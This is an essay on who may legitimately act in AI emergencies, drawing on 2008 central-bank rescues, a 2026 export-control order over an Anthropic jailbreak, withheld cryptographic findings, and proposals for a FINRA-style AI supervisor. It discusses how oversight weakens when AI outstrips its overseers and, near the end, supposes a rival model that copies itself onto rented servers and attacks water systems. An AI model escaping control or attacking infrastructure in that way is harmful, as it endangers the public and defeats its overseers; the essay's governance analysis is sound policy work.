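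The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. The order therefore resembles the Fed's purchase of Bear Stearns' assets. In both cases, officials stretched a real power, over exports in one and loans in the other, to cover something lawmakers had probably not foreseen.

The order was suitably brief for an emergency measure. The department exempted a list of named organizations in late June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, and lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look actively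 for security problems and address them.

The order did much worse on process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

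A political motive is also hard to rule out. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The jailbreak may still have been dangerous, but a statute with published criteria would have made it easier to tell whether the order was a security decision or a punishment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a law days before the letter arrived.

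### What the companies restricted themselves

OpenAI announced a restriction of its own in September. It said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A restriction reduces sales, which is some evidence of sincerity, but telling investors that a model is too powerful to release freely also advertises it.

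Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) made a more consequential decision on December 5, when they announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps passwords, payments and messages private by relying on mathematical problems that nobody should be able to solve quickly. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the findings promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods.

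Three US agencies had already issued a warning on December 2. They disclosed that AI companies had made the discoveries, and the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to the newer standards (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

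The Fed hid its borrowers' names in 2008 to avoid runs. Anthropic and OpenAI had a similar reason for secrecy, because describing a weakness in a cipher can show criminals where to attack. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the decision. Congress eventually forced the Fed to publish the names, but the companies did not commit in their statement to publishing the findings later.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other improved attacks on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication carried little risk. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack by running the code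 against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to check because it only made an attack faster. A computer can verify a formal proof of such a result, but human experts may still have to confirm that it proves the right claim.

In December outside experts had no code to run, so the public had to rely on the two companies and the government. It was unclear how freely the companies were deciding. On December 8 the NSA denied that it was slowing down technology, after media reports that it was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and had pressured the companies into pausing their own work (The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026)). If those reports were right, the decision to pause was partly the government's, although no official had issued an order that a court could review.

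### A supervisor modeled on the brokers' regulator

The June order and the pressure on OpenAI, which changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, led both industry and officials to look for a more regular arrangement. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) attracted the most interest as an example to follow. This private, industry-funded body writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Every brokerage firm has to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, can change FINRA's rules and hear appeals from its decisions.

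Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposed a version for AI in April, a body that every leading developer would have to join. Voluntary promises tend to fail because a company that spends longer on safety tests loses customers to rivals that do not, so the body would hold all its members to the same tests. It could also pay engineers market salaries and update minor rules immediately, which a government agency would struggle to do. If a model scored too high on a test of its ability to help make biological weapons, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. The body could suspend a model released without them.

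By July the idea had powerful supporters. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis published a similar plan, and OpenAI's Sam Altman praised it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had accused the Fed of making political choices, helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal, but Trump had not yet seen it.

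*Trump v. Slaughter* complicates any such plan. An AI commission that wrote binding rules and took companies to court would look much like the Federal Trade Commission and could not easily claim the Fed's historical exception, so the president could probably dismiss its members at will. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one government supervisor over another. It proposes making the private body's board independent instead. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, only the board could remove them, and members without business ties to the industry would outnumber the industry's representatives.

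This protects the board from the president much better than it protects its rules. Under American constitutional law, a private body's rules cannot bind anyone until a government agency approves them, and some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to change them. A president who controlled the agency could therefore block a rule without dismissing anyone. Thomas would require the agency to give reasons for its changes and let courts review them. That would help with ordinary rules but be slow in an emergency.

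The design also weakens input legitimacy. If neither voters nor the president can remove the people who decide whether a model is safe, those people's authority depends on the statute and on how well they perform, as the Fed's does. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen member companies, compared with more than 3,000 at FINRA. In an emergency, some board members might be deciding whether to suspend their closest competitor's main product, which is a good reason to give outsiders the majority.

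### Whether overseers can still judge the results

Any supervisor, public or private, has to understand what it supervises. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) treats central banks as the best-developed example of how this can work, then asks what would happen if the expert were an AI system far more capable than any human.

Rost divides accountability into three parts, following the political scientist Mark Bovens. Overseers need to be able to see what an institution does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences if it performs badly. A central bank publishes minutes, its leaders testify to legislators, and politicians can decline to reappoint them. This works because the gap in knowledge between the bank and its overseers is limited. Legislators with staff economists can check whether inflation is on target and whether the testimony makes sense.

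The three checks also back one another up. A central bank that explains its thinking poorly may still have to face a committee that can question it. Rost argues that all three would weaken at once with a vastly superior AI system, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge performance for themselves. If each check misses a serious error 30 percent of the time, all three miss it 2.7 percent of the time when they are independent, but 30 percent of the time when they rely on the same understanding and fail together.

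Rost's account of central banks fits interest-rate decisions better than rescues. Inflation figures come out every month, but the benefits of a rescue can only be estimated, and legislators in 2008 did not know who was borrowing from the Fed's wider programs. If overseers had this much trouble with human experts, Rost's warning about AI becomes more serious.

This problem applies to today's AI companies in a milder form. Rost distinguishes reasoning that someone is hiding from reasoning that no human could follow. The withheld cryptographic findings are the first kind, since specialists could presumably judge them if the companies showed them. But even this milder problem can be hard to fix. Rost's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. The developer kept its method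 as a trade secret, and the court settled for making judges read warnings about the program's limits.

Rost also considers output legitimacy, and thinks the strongest argument for giving an AI system authority is that a better decision-maker should decide. This argument requires a standard that people can apply without the system's help. If only the system can tell whether a measure of success captures what people care about, people who rely on the measure are relying on the system to judge itself.

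### What planners took from 2008

Chatham House, a London think tank, used the financial crisis in 2026 as a guide to preparing for AI crises. It compared the crisis with the Covid-19 pandemic and with WannaCry, a computer attack in 2017 that locked files on more than 200,000 machines in about a day. It concluded that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because four conditions held together:

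- All the major economies suffered similar harm, so they had reason to cooperate.
- Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed.
- Experts understood how financial panics spread and could agree quickly on what was happening.
- A few institutions had enough authority to act fast.

In the pandemic, by contrast, governments disagreed about the origin of the disease and distrusted one another, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. The comparison is useful, but it makes 2008 look clearer than it was, since economists still disagree about what caused the worst of the panic. Chatham House itself acknowledges that the success of the response "remains disputed". Three cases are also too few to show which of the four conditions mattered.

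The fourth condition raises the problem of legitimacy most directly. Chatham House credits concentrated authority with bypassing the usual vetoes, but one of those vetoes is a legislature's power to refuse. It also says that responses tend to stall when people dispute who is in charge. On that view, authority that people accept beforehand is a practical advantage in a crisis as well as a democratic requirement.

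The June order met few of the four conditions. Lutnick had concentrated authority, but Anthropic and the government could not agree on what the jailbreak did, no agency had a prepared procedure for withdrawing a model, and only one company bore the direct cost.

Chatham House therefore wants governments to set up contingency powers before a crisis. Defined triggers would activate these powers automatically, letting officials demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, subject to courts and strict transparency rules. It also wants AI safety institutes to have a formal role in crisis response, and developers to build in switches that pause a system. As with triggers for financial panics, the defined triggers may not cover the next danger. But the institutes already test the newest models, so they could judge an emergency claim faster than a court or a legislature.

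### Three kinds of actor

The right to act in an AI emergency depends heavily on whose system an actor wants to stop. A government agency may use an emergency statute, a company may restrict its own model, and a company or group may try to disable someone else's AI. The table compares these three cases on five points that mattered in 2008 and 2012.

| | Agency using an emergency statute | Company restricting its own model | Company or group disabling other people's AI |
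|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authority | Yes, if the statute covers the act | Ownership, within its contracts and the law | Normally none |
| Reversibility | High if the order expires or officials can lift it | High, since the company can restore access | Low if the act destroys data or equipment |
| Observable results | Lost access is plain, prevented attacks are not | The same, and the company holds most of the evidence | Damage is plain, and the danger may vanish with the evidence |
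| Capable reviewers | Courts, legislators and government testers | Testers the company chooses to admit | Investigators and courts, afterwards |
| Possible removal | The president can dismiss the officials, and voters can replace the president | Directors or shareholders, and customers can leave | No office to remove them from, only prosecution |

The agency has the best claim to act, but only when the statute covers what it does. The June order was reversible and came from an official appointed by an elected president, but its legal basis was doubtful. Its secrecy also weakened the reviewers, because people can't challenge a letter they haven't seen.

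A company hardly needs a theory of emergency power to justify restricting its own model, just as a carmaker doesn't need democratic authorization to stop selling a faulty car. The comparison weakens as other people depend more on the product. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and some of them may use such a model to defend their own computers, so withdrawing it suddenly could cause harm as well as prevent it.

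The decision on cryptography goes further, because the companies restricted access to their own discoveries about weaknesses in systems that other people use. Someone deciding how urgently to replace a hospital's encryption had to decide without knowing which methods were weak. The companies had a strong reason to begin with secrecy, since they could publish later but could not take back a published attack. That reason becomes weaker once defenders have had time to change their systems.

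Disabling other people's AI is by far the hardest action to justify. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally makes it a crime to deliberately damage someone else's computer without authorization. The method also matters a great deal. A security researcher acting independently stopped the WannaCry attack from spreading by buying an unused web address, which disabled only the attackers' software and didn't involve taking anyone's property or breaking into anyone's machine. A group that erased a company's model because it feared what the model might do would also be acting on its own initiative, but it would be destroying the company's property to prevent a harm that might never happen.

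### When several people can each act alone

Only the Fed can create unlimited dollars, and only the ECB could make the promise Draghi made. But several AI companies may have similar models, findings and abilities to interfere with someone else's system. If each can act alone, the company most inclined to act in effect makes the decision.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. If five companies are considering a drastic step that would do more harm than good, each may independently have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the step is warranted. The chance that all five hold back is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. That leaves about a 41 percent chance that at least one goes ahead, even though every company is careful and well-meaning.

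The table shows how a vote changes the odds, keeping the 10 percent chance of error and assuming that each person or company has an 80 percent chance of recognizing a warranted step.

| Who has to be convinced | Chance of acting when it is a mistake | Chance of acting when it is warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five independent actors | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| A single decision-maker | 10% | 80% |
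| Three members of a five-member board | 0.9% | 94% |
| Five members of a seven-member board, as at the Fed | 0.02% | 85% |

A five-member board that decides by majority vote makes fewer mistaken interventions and misses fewer emergencies than a single decision-maker. The Fed's stricter rule almost eliminates mistaken interventions but results in more missed emergencies. Five actors deciding separately almost never miss an emergency, but they act wrongly about two times in five. That arrangement could still be the best one if a missed emergency would be vastly worse than a mistaken intervention.

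These figures overstate a board's advantage, because members who read the same staff memo tend to make the same mistake. A leader can also commit the others before they vote, as Draghi did in London. The curse is also weaker if companies share the same evidence and make the same mistakes. If all five always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a mistaken action would fall back to 10 percent.

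A company that is alone in wanting to act should treat that as evidence against acting. Suppose the same error rates apply and the step is equally likely beforehand to be warranted or not. If exactly one of the five companies favors it, the chance that it is warranted falls to about 2 percent, because more of them would usually favor a warranted step. If the company knows something the others do not, it should show them the evidence before acting, or show a government testing institute if rivals cannot safely see it.

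Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this with their cryptographic findings. Each had found weaknesses separately. They told the government and jointly announced the restrictions. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, so it is unclear how far each confirmed the other's work. Secrecy also works only if everyone who makes the discovery keeps it secret. If five companies hold a dangerous finding and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, there is a 41 percent chance that it gets out. The two companies pointed out in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

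### The case for acting without authorization

Suppose engineers at an AI company discover late on a Saturday that a rival's model has copied itself onto thousands of rented servers and is attacking water systems. They find a flaw that would let them shut the copies down. They call the rival and the government but can't reach anyone with the authority to decide. By Monday, people may have died and the model may have spread too far to stop.

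Defenders of intervention have a better argument here than central bankers had in 2008. Economies recover from depressions, and legislators can then judge what officials did, but some AI disasters might leave no one able to approve or punish. Legislatures also knew about the danger and chose not to say who should respond, so it seems odd to treat their silence as a ban on every response. And many legal systems excuse people who break a rule to prevent a much greater and immediate harm, so the engineers can reasonably ask why they may break down a door to put out a fire but not break into a server to stop an AI disaster.

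The comparison depends on everyone being able to recognize the fire. Neighbors can see smoke, but the danger from a model may be visible only to a few specialists, who may work for its competitor. In June the government believed that a jailbreak threatened national security, while Anthropic believed that it exposed a handful of known flaws, though both had skilled people looking at it. The engineers could also be sincere and wrong, and several other teams might be considering the same step that night.

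There will also usually be somebody to ask. Lutnick's letter arrived on a Friday evening and both models were offline that night, so government can move within hours once an official has decided. In the cryptography case, the companies had time to consult the government closely on what to disclose. Someone who could have asked but expected a refusal is in the same position as the ECB's defenders in 2012, except that they have no public office or statute to rely on.

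These objections still apply when the stakes are very large, because almost anyone can claim such stakes. A group that sees a 1 percent chance of a disaster killing a billion people will calculate that preventing it saves ten million lives on average. It could use that figure to justify nearly any damage to other people's property, and even a considerable risk to their lives. A rival group could use the same arithmetic to justify stopping the first one. If the model belongs to another country's government, that government may mistake the intervention for a military attack, and the calculation rarely includes its response.

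Defenders can fairly answer that these replies still allow unauthorized action in rare cases. The engineers on Saturday night have a case for it if the attack is under way, the evidence is plain and nobody answers the telephone. Even then, they have the authority to cut the copies off from their own company's servers, and they can warn the firms that rent out the rest, which can suspend those accounts under their own contracts. If that fails and they decide to break in, they should choose an interruption the owner can reverse, preserve the evidence and tell the authorities what they did as soon as someone picks up.
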